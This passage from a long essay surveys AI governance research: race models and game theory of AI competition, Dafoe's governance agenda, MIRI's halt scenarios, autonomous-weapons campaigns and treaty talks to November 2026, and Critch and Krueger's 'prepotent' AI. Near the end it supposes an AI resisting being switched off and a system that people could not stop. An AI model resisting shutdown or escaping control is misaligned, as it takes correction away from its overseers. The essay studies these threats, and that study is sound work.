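Each team does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. So both teams are hasty, each gets a payoff of 0.30 instead of 0.45, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 40%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both teams know how to build the safer system.

In the full model, teams can choose any level of safety, and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with n teams is

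1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity therefore both increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
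| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while teams that don't know who is ahead have no particular lead to defend. There could also be many teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

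The model's weakest assumption is that every increase in safety slows development. If safer systems are also more useful, teams have much less reason to neglect safety. The model also does not allow for agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a remedy.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

If enmity falls to 0.5 in the simplified example, two careful teams get 0.675 each, while a team that switches to haste against a careful rival gets only 0.60. Being careful therefore becomes the best reply to a careful rival. Haste is still the best reply to a hasty one, because a hasty team gets 0.45 and a careful team gets 0.30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which both sides prefer to cooperate, but only if each trusts the other to do so.

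*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same structure by a different route. Here two sides choose between building a superintelligence and pausing. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and p the probability of that. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

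p > W / (W + D)

Above that threshold, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay notes that the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

W is the hardest number to estimate. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a strong personal reason to build it. If that makes W as large as D, the threshold rises to 50%. The essay also concedes that each side needs assurance that the other has really paused, which is mostly a problem of verification.

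Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, finds that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, so it can't show whether a halt would hold. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

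The result about information may not carry over either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can only react to each other, whereas teams that have agreed on a pace need to see whether the others are keeping to it.

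So the racing argument supports studying governance but gives little reason to think that agreements are hopeless. It also makes technical research politically useful, because better evidence about p could change which game governments believe they are playing.

### Dafoe's map of the field

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) gave the new field its first broad agenda. Racing to develop AI was only one of his reasons for thinking that institutions matter. He listed four catastrophic risks, only one of which was AI that doesn't share human values. The others were lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition so intense that everyone has to sacrifice what they value to keep up.

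These three could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. For example, a country with an AI that can find hidden missile submarines might be tempted to strike first, even if the AI never malfunctioned. Dafoe called such dangers systemic risks, as opposed to accidents. He wrote that people could greatly reduce all four risks with the right institutions, but that doing so without them might take "a technical miracle".

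Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018) divides the research into three clusters, which it compares to parts of planning a city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel, studying AI politics is like finding out what developers and residents want, and studying ideal governance is like drawing up a master plan.

The first cluster, the technical landscape, covers what AI will be able to do, in what order and how suddenly, and how much it would cost to make it safe. Dafoe divided opinions on that cost into three views. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe takes 1–10% of the cost of developing a system, on the medium view 10–100%, and on the hard view more than 100%. Ordinary regulation may be enough if the easy view is right, but probably not if safety takes two extra years and rivals are six months behind.

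He proposed methods including economic modelling, surveys of experts and measurement of computing power, data, talent and money. He cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. He also said that a good forecasting question has a clear answer and a probability not too far from 50%, because people learn little from a list of unlikely events that fail to happen.

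Later researchers treated computing power as something governments could control as well as measure. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power suits regulation because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count and withhold chips, and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

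**AI politics.** The second cluster covers the behaviour of governments, companies and the public. Dafoe asked whether autonomous weapons could let a dictator do without the consent of soldiers, historically a check on rulers. He asked whether a few companies would capture most of the profits from AI, and when a state would take control of its country's AI research. He also asked whether a small lead in an AI race is always more dangerous than a large one. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests it is, but Dafoe pointed to an economic model in which the race is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

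For this cluster he wanted formal theory, statistics, scenario planning, close contact with the people involved, and historical cases such as the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He described four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, the second would also check compliance, the third would enforce it, and the strongest would develop the dangerous technology itself and hold a monopoly on it.

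The work that followed included a survey of public opinion, a subject that interested Dafoe because of Sputnik. The Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that the Soviet satellite was unimportant, but within months the public reaction had transformed American technology policy. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% told the pollster Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

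**Ideal governance.** The third cluster covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough: which values different groups share, which institutions could serve those values, and how to describe the benefits so that rivals want to take part. Dafoe saw a conflict between security and autonomy. Preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI might require extensive surveillance of AI projects, or central control over them, and a would-be tyrant could seize the same powers. He wanted to recruit political scientists who already study constitutions, and experts on ethics, psychology and religion. He admitted that this was the least developed part of the agenda.

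One of his concrete suggestions was to agree now to share future wealth, while nobody knows who will have it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at FHI developed this into the "windfall clause", a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they reach an extraordinary share of the world economy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) combines the clause with Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Sharing the prize should make teams less reckless, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. But it is unclear who could hold such a powerful company to its promise.

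Dafoe deliberately didn't rank his questions. He wrote mainly for people who put extreme risks first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He advised them to weigh each question's importance, tractability and neglect against their own skills, or to start with whichever question interested them most. This is sensible advice for a new field that needs many kinds of people, but it also means that almost any later work on AI policy fits somewhere in the agenda, which makes the agenda's influence difficult to measure.

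### Misuse becomes a subject of its own

In February 2018, six months before Dafoe's agenda, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which FHI, CSER and OpenAI produced with security and civil-liberties organisations. The earlier technical agendas had mostly dealt with systems that fail to do what their owners intend. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had treated misuse as a related but separate subject. Two of them, Amodei and Steinhardt, also co-authored the 2018 report.

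Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead and expected AI to change attacks in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so a criminal could send thousands of fraudulent emails, each tailored to its victim. It would make new attacks possible, such as imitating a person's voice. And it would make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They considered computer security, physical attacks such as drone attacks, and politics, including surveillance and propaganda.

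The most contentious suggestion in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was that researchers might sometimes withhold or delay a result, as security experts do when they find a flaw in software. A year later, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two of the paper's co-authors, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, worked there, so its ideas could directly influence the decision. The risk of misuse also makes openness harder to judge, because publishing a model lets outsiders check it for accident risks but also lets them use it for attacks.

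### Three later agendas and what they want

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, covers the tools that policies depend on. It sorts problems by task, such as assessing, verifying or securing something, and by whether the task concerns data, computing power, models or their use. One problem is how a company could prove what it used its chips for without revealing trade secrets. Dafoe had asked in 2018 whether outsiders could observe that an AI is safe, and this agenda breaks his question into problems that computer scientists can work on. It doesn't commit readers to a particular policy, because a regulator and treaty inspectors could use many of the same tools.

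MIRI's Technical Governance Team does have a preferred policy. Its agenda of May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, addresses the American national security community as well as researchers. It describes four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them
- US National Project: the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls it worldwide
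- Light-Touch: companies continue with little government intervention, roughly as they did in 2025
- Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects

The team rated the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
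| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt might last for decades, until researchers understand AI well enough to resume. The team separates the off switch from the halt so that people who don't yet want a halt can still support having the ability to impose one. This is a good argument, since the monitoring needed for an off switch would also help against terrorism. The team's practical questions include which chips governments would have to monitor and how they could detect cheating.

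The ratings are less convincing. They are the team's own judgements, and the halt seems to get its low scores on the assumption that it works. The team mentions the difficulty of achieving a halt only in a separate list of drawbacks. If a major power refused to join, enforcing the halt could lead to war. The team is more sceptical about sabotage, which depends on security being strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the project.

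*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), written by 29 authors led from Oxford, starts from the way engineers manage risk in medical devices or aircraft. It covers five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. It also sorts the problems by cause, separating those where scientists disagree on an answer from those where AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management and those where organisations fail to do what everybody agrees they should. More experiments would help settle the scientific disagreements but would not help much when organisations fail to follow agreed practice.

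They offer no solutions of their own, and they warn that a short list of problems may just mean that few people have looked.

The two most recent agendas disagree about the goal. Ziosi and colleagues take risk management to mean bringing a risk down to an acceptable level, and they write mainly for organisations that will go on building and using AI. MIRI's team thinks that nobody can currently do this for superintelligence, and that managing the risk while development continues therefore means accepting a high chance of extinction. Their main disagreement is over whether tests and safeguards can improve as fast as the systems do. Dafoe's agenda leaves room for both positions. The groups have more in common on the tools, since a company can't show that a risk is acceptable, and a government can't enforce a halt, without trustworthy ways to measure what an AI can do.

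### From questions to laws and institutions

By late 2026 some of Dafoe's questions had at least partial answers in law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Abraham and colleagues call the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI, requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI, and other countries followed. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

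American companies had made promises rather than accepted binding federal rules. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). By the criteria of 2015, it is easy to adopt but hard to enforce. It also does not reduce the prize for winning the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which applies a race model to the accord, treats the contest for that prize as one of three reasons to race, alongside impatience and the fact that other people bear part of the danger.

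Only the weakest of Dafoe's four international bodies had begun to take shape, and only as separate national and regional efforts. Ziosi and colleagues list guidance from Britain's institute and frameworks from the European Commission, the American standards agency and China's internet regulator. No international body could inspect an AI project and punish a violation. Diplomats were also still working out what rules to write on weapons.

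The careers of the people involved are the best evidence that the agendas influenced any of this. Dafoe's programme at FHI became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford University in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Jade Leung, who helped to found it and whom Dafoe thanks in his agenda, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the group of experts who drafted the European code of practice for general models. Dafoe went to DeepMind. Brian Tse and Robert Trager, whom he also thanks, co-wrote the Oxford agenda, as did Richard Mallah, who helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

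These careers make it likely that GovAI trained people whom governments later needed. When ministers wanted to set up an institute quickly in 2023, few others had spent years on the subject. But it is much less clear that the agenda determined what the institutions do. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave politicians a reason to act whether or not they had heard of FHI. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was largely a product-safety law, and legislators added rules for general models only during the negotiations. Regulators also already used audits, standards and incident reports for aircraft and medicines.

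Ideas that hardly anyone outside this circle had proposed provide a stronger test. One of them, the windfall clause, remains a voluntary proposal. Dafoe's questions about who should control a superintelligence, and how to keep that power from being seized, have made even less progress in law.

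## Autonomous weapons as a research question and a campaign

The 2015 priorities included lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty through which states restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

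Russell and colleagues gave these weapons one of five entries under law and ethics, in the short-term part of their list. They wrote it entirely as questions, among them:

- Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war?
- If governments should ban them, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough, and can anyone enforce the ban?
- If they are legal, how can armed forces use them so that particular people remain responsible?
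- What counts as "meaningful human control", the contested standard for how far people must decide on a weapon's use of force?
- Would they make governments readier to fight, or start battles by accident?
- Would they become the favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists?

Russell and colleagues noted that some organisations wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but did not take a side themselves. They placed the weapons under a short-term heading, which made sense because a drone that hunts people has to recognise and follow them but doesn't need general intelligence. This placement also meant that autonomous weapons entered the agenda as a legal and ethical problem, with no claim that they threatened human survival.

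### The open letter of July 2015

Six months later, Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. GBH (2015) reported that the letter was Russell's idea, and Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped to organise it. Russell and Tegmark, two of the three people who had asked in January whether a ban could work, were now campaigning for one.

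In a text that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated, the signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead. They reasoned that every significant military power could mass-produce the weapons, which need no costly or rare materials. They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and then to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

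This was a forceful argument, but it left most of the January questions open:

| Question in January 2015 | Treatment in the July letter |
|---|---|
| Compliance with humanitarian law | Not discussed |
| Definition of autonomy | A one-line description with examples: a quadcopter that hunts people may count, a cruise missile does not |
| Enforcement | No mechanism, only precedents such as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons |
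| Responsibility | Not discussed |
| Meaningful human control | Part of the demand, but undefined |
| Readiness to fight, accidental war | A lower threshold for war is mentioned and set aside; accidental war is missing |
| Oppressors and terrorists | A confident yes |

Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the open letter was deliberately vague about autonomy because diplomats would bargain over the definition at the last minute. He said some existing "fire and forget" weapons sounded autonomous to him. The vagueness was reasonable diplomacy, but it also let people sign who would have disagreed about which weapons to ban.

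The silence on enforcement is harder to defend. The arms-race argument depends on the weapons being cheap and easy to make, which also makes cheating hard to detect. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ only in its software from one that doesn't. Walsh pointed to the ban on blinding lasers and said no arms company had sold them since. The comparison is limited, because armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they have for drones.

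The signatories didn't all fear the same thing. Mark Gubrud of the University of North Carolina dismissed the idea that a small state or group could gain much from such weapons, and worried instead about the great powers stockpiling them in a new Cold War. If he is right, a ban would need to bind only a few countries, though those countries would give up the most.

### Who signed, and what they committed to

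By the time the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots circulated the text, 20,171 people had signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute now gives a total of 34,378. The partial list in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* includes Hinton, LeCun, Horvitz and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It also includes Etzioni, who is sceptical of long-term AI risk, so people clearly didn't have to fear superintelligence to sign. Some also had a professional motive, as the signatories wrote that AI weapons could tarnish their field and create a public backlash against it.

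Signing did not commit anyone to anything. Russell said it would be consistent, at least in theory, to argue for a ban while developing AI weapons to defend one's country against an unprovoked attack by a stronger enemy. He also noted that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, because they don't kill anyone.

In January 2017 the participants in FLI's Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. The eighteenth is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". This repeats the aim of the 2015 letter but leaves out the call for a ban, probably because more people could agree to it without one.

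Company founders wrote to the UN that August in Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). They welcomed the CCW's decision to set up a formal group of experts and offered technical advice. They regretted that the group's first meeting, due to start the next day, had been cancelled because a few states hadn't paid their contributions. They asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the word "ban". Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, nevertheless presented the letter as a call for one. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release. The letter does not by itself show that these founders supported a ban.

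The pledge of July 2018 went furthest. Its signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who did, which closed the gap that Russell had described in 2015. They also addressed the January question about responsibility, arguing that a machine should never make a life-or-death decision for which nobody would be culpable. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed. DeepMind signed as an organisation but Google did not, although Jeffrey Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed as an individual. Nobody was assigned to check whether signatories kept the pledge.

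### MIRI, FHI and CSER

Of the four groups that worried most about existential risk, only FLI campaigned as an organisation. Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists FLI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley among the organisations that signed, but not MIRI, FHI or CSER. Their absence doesn't prove that they disagreed with the pledge. FHI and CSER belonged to universities, which are often reluctant to take political positions, although University College London did sign.

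CSER came closest to an endorsement. Its news item *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported the first letter and noted that CSER's co-founders Tallinn and Price had signed it, as had its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell. CSER didn't state a position of its own. Several of these signatories also had close ties to FLI, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of CSER's view.

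FHI mostly treated military AI as something to study. Dewey worked there when he co-wrote the January questions, and Bostrom sat on FLI's board when it organised the pledge, according to Fortune (2018). FHI researchers returned to the subject in the 2018 report on malicious use and in Dafoe's governance agenda. Three of Dafoe's colleagues and co-authors in that research programme also helped find out what AI researchers thought.

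MIRI left autonomous weapons out of both its technical agendas, which follows from how it chose problems. A weapon that kills exactly the people its owner selects does what its owner intends, so it isn't an alignment failure. The problem also wasn't neglected by MIRI's standard, because humanitarian organisations were already working on it.

### Was it a good use of their time?

Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of FLI, defended the campaign in a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He had noticed that many effective altruists doubted the subject's importance, but he had not seen them explain why at length.

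He first argued that an agreement on weapons would be practice for governing far more powerful AI. Rival states would have to agree on limits to a military technology and learn how to verify compliance. They are unlikely to manage this for superintelligence if they have never tried it on anything easier.

He also argued that some autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A thousand remotely piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, any of whom might refuse an order or talk about it later. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people can launch all of them, and the number of victims depends mainly on how many drones they can afford. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a similar case in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American in 2015.

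Aguirre's last argument was that two automated forces facing each other across a border may react to a false alarm, and then to each other's reactions, escalating the conflict before any officer understands what is happening. If the countries have nuclear weapons, a skirmish that nobody ordered could end in catastrophe.

The simplest objection is that autonomous weapons make up a small share of existential risk. Even a massacre by drones would leave most of humanity alive, so these weapons would have to lead to something else, such as nuclear war or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, to cause extinction or permanent catastrophe. For that reason, escalation seems to be the strongest of Aguirre's arguments. But it supports rules that limit how quickly weapons may respond and keep them away from nuclear forces at least as much as it supports a ban on weapons that target people.

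Kyle Bogosian doubted that a ban was even desirable. In *On AI Weapons*, posted on the same forum in 2019, he concluded with much uncertainty that lethal autonomous weapons were somewhat more likely to do good than harm. He advised anyone who still opposed them to work directly for a treaty and not to stir up general hostility to the weapons in Western countries. Such hostility could restrain only one side and make military officials less willing to listen to the same researchers about accidents and loss of control. Russell's exemption for anti-missile systems partly answers this concern, since armed forces would keep many automated defences. Some former military officials have also supported stronger negotiations.

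Within days of the 2015 letter, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that no treaty could stop people from building autonomous weapons because the technology was too cheap and too useful. He preferred to make armed robots behave ethically, perhaps better than soldiers do. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine that this was inconsistent. They argued that if trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, it makes little sense to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those laws. This is a good answer to the hope for ethical robots, but it doesn't show that a treaty would keep the weapons from dictators and terrorists.

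### What machine-learning researchers thought

The letters and the pledge show what their signatories believed, but not how common those views were. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed a broader group for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military uses, chosen at random, and rated whether other researchers in their country should work on them.

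| Military use | Average rating, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Share strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

So researchers did not reject military work in general. On average they slightly favoured research on logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. For autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about three-quarters of all respondents opposed the work at least somewhat.

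These answers concern a hypothetical case, and it is easier to threaten resignation in a questionnaire than at work. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where few would ever face the choice. The one real test had come in 2018, when some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company analysed images for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

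The survey also makes the worry about alienating militaries more concrete. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to develop and use AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. The Pentagon's Minerva programme helped fund the survey, so this distrust had not stopped researchers and the military from cooperating to study it.

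### Geneva, November 2026

Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments in the UN talks to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross identified the CCW's review conference in November as the chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so.

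The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments left open whether the accord would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The CCW's 128 states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

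Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement. Tegmark complained that states had decided to go on talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". A mandate to draft rules is more than the talks had produced before, but the countries that objected in 2026 can object again in 2028. Activists told reporters that armed drones had already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

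As practice for harder treaties, the campaign has been discouraging, but it may be a poor guide to a treaty on superintelligence. A ban on autonomous weapons would require the strongest armies to give up an advantage. An AI that escaped control would also harm the country that built it, so governments that believed in that danger would have a selfish reason to agree to a treaty, which they lack with autonomous weapons.

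Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a process outside the CCW. The campaign against landmines succeeded this way in 1997, when Canada and other governments left the consensus talks and wrote their own treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still serves a humanitarian purpose, because it reduces the number of mines and makes their use shameful. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would not stop an arms race among them, which was FLI's original concern.

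### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The pledge relied on companies refusing to take part while there were no laws. In 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for a partial refusal. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported that October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

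Anthropic's objection was narrower than that of the 2018 pledge, whose signatories rejected fully autonomous weapons on principle. In a statement in February, Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day matter for national defence.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

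Tegmark responded to the Pentagon's ultimatum in February by calling on lawmakers to make such limits legally binding, arguing that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy. The dispute supports his argument, because a company that refuses can lose business to a less scrupulous rival, and the court's reasoning makes refusal even riskier for any company that sells to the government.

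### How much credit FLI deserves

Other organisations had started this campaign. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, began work in 2013. The talks in Geneva were in their second year when FLI published its first letter. "Meaningful human control", the standard in FLI's demand, came from the British disarmament group Article 36. In 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter as "swelling the ranks" of an existing movement, which seems accurate.

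FLI brought in people whom the older groups could not easily reach. Diplomats could dismiss a human-rights lawyer's forecast about the technology more easily than one from the heads of leading AI laboratories. The letter also shifted attention from whether robots could obey the laws of war to what would happen once such weapons were widespread. The letter may have helped bring about the formal expert group that governments agreed to set up in December 2016. But a coalition of campaigners and sympathetic governments was already pressing for more ambitious talks, and nobody can separate the two influences.

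Its effect on researchers is just as hard to measure. The 2019 survey found strong opposition to work on autonomous weapons, but there is no comparable survey from before 2015. People who already opposed the weapons were also the most likely to sign. Google's decision on Project Maven came in June 2018, a month before the pledge, and its employees had organised the protest against the project themselves. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons. DeepMind, by then part of Google's AI division, was still listed as a signatory of the pledge.

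## How the agendas differed and what they left out

The authors of the early agendas often knew each other and feared similar outcomes, but they gave newcomers very different work to do.

| | Priorities linked to FLI (2015) | MIRI (2014) | "Concrete Problems" (2016) | FHI governance agenda (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Present systems and AI that surpasses people | AI more capable than people | Learning systems of the day and their successors | Advanced AI |
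| Kind of failure | Bugs, wrong requirements, attacks, loss of control, economic and legal harm | A capable system pursues the wrong goal or resists correction | Accidents from a wrong objective, costly oversight or poor learning | War, tyranny, ruinous competition, misaligned AI |
| Method | Whatever each discipline uses, including formal proof | Mathematics | Experiments on small, existing systems | History, surveys, forecasting, formal models |
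| Who should do the work | AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists | A few mathematicians and computer scientists | Machine-learning researchers | Social scientists and policy researchers |
| Governance | A few questions and six criteria | Absent | Named as a neighbouring subject | The whole subject |
| Weapons | A set of legal and ethical questions | Absent | Military effects named in passing | Effects on war and on dictators' power |

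Suppose a student worries that a future AI might resist being switched off. A student following MIRI would write down a utility function and try to prove that an agent with that function has no reason to touch its off switch. One following Amodei and colleagues would train an agent in a toy world with an off switch and watch what it does. One following Dafoe would ask who should have authority over the switch, and how a rival country could check that it works. All three approaches fit the priorities of Russell and colleagues, so readers of that agenda could choose the one that suited their own training.

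The method also determines how soon the student would notice a mistake. Experiments reveal mistakes soonest. A proposal for an institution may not get a real test until a crisis, so governance researchers have to rely on past cases.

The agendas' time horizons differ less than the table suggests, because Amodei and colleagues also had more powerful systems in mind when they chose problems to study in existing ones.

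### Extinction as an explicit subject

Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal thought that the technical agendas had avoided the main issue, existential risk from AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they wrote that no technical agenda they knew of discussed it at length. They compared five agendas, including the three technical ones in the table.

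The complaint is fair, although the earlier authors had clearly thought about the danger. Russell and colleagues quote the Stanford study's concern that superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity", and Soares and Fallenstein wrote of "catastrophic damage". Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out extreme scenarios. Critch and Krueger suggest several reasons for the reticence: computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do, safety problems were easier to explain with small, concrete applications, and the subject reminded people of science fiction.

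Some researchers wanted to discuss extinction openly because a safety method that works on present systems may fail on stronger ones and leave people with a false sense of security. For example, switching off a faulty system may no longer be safe if that system runs the food supply.

Their argument that people should worry about their own technology more than about nature uses Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at

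(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, during which natural conditions changed little, so the chance of natural extinction in the next century is at most about 1/102, or 1%. This suggests that if extinction does come soon, people will probably have caused it, but it doesn't show that AI is the most likely way.

Critch and Krueger define a "prepotent" AI system by its effects, without relying on the idea of superintelligence. Such a system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to try. It would not need to be more intelligent than people in every respect. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond. They think great skill at research or at manipulating people could also be enough.

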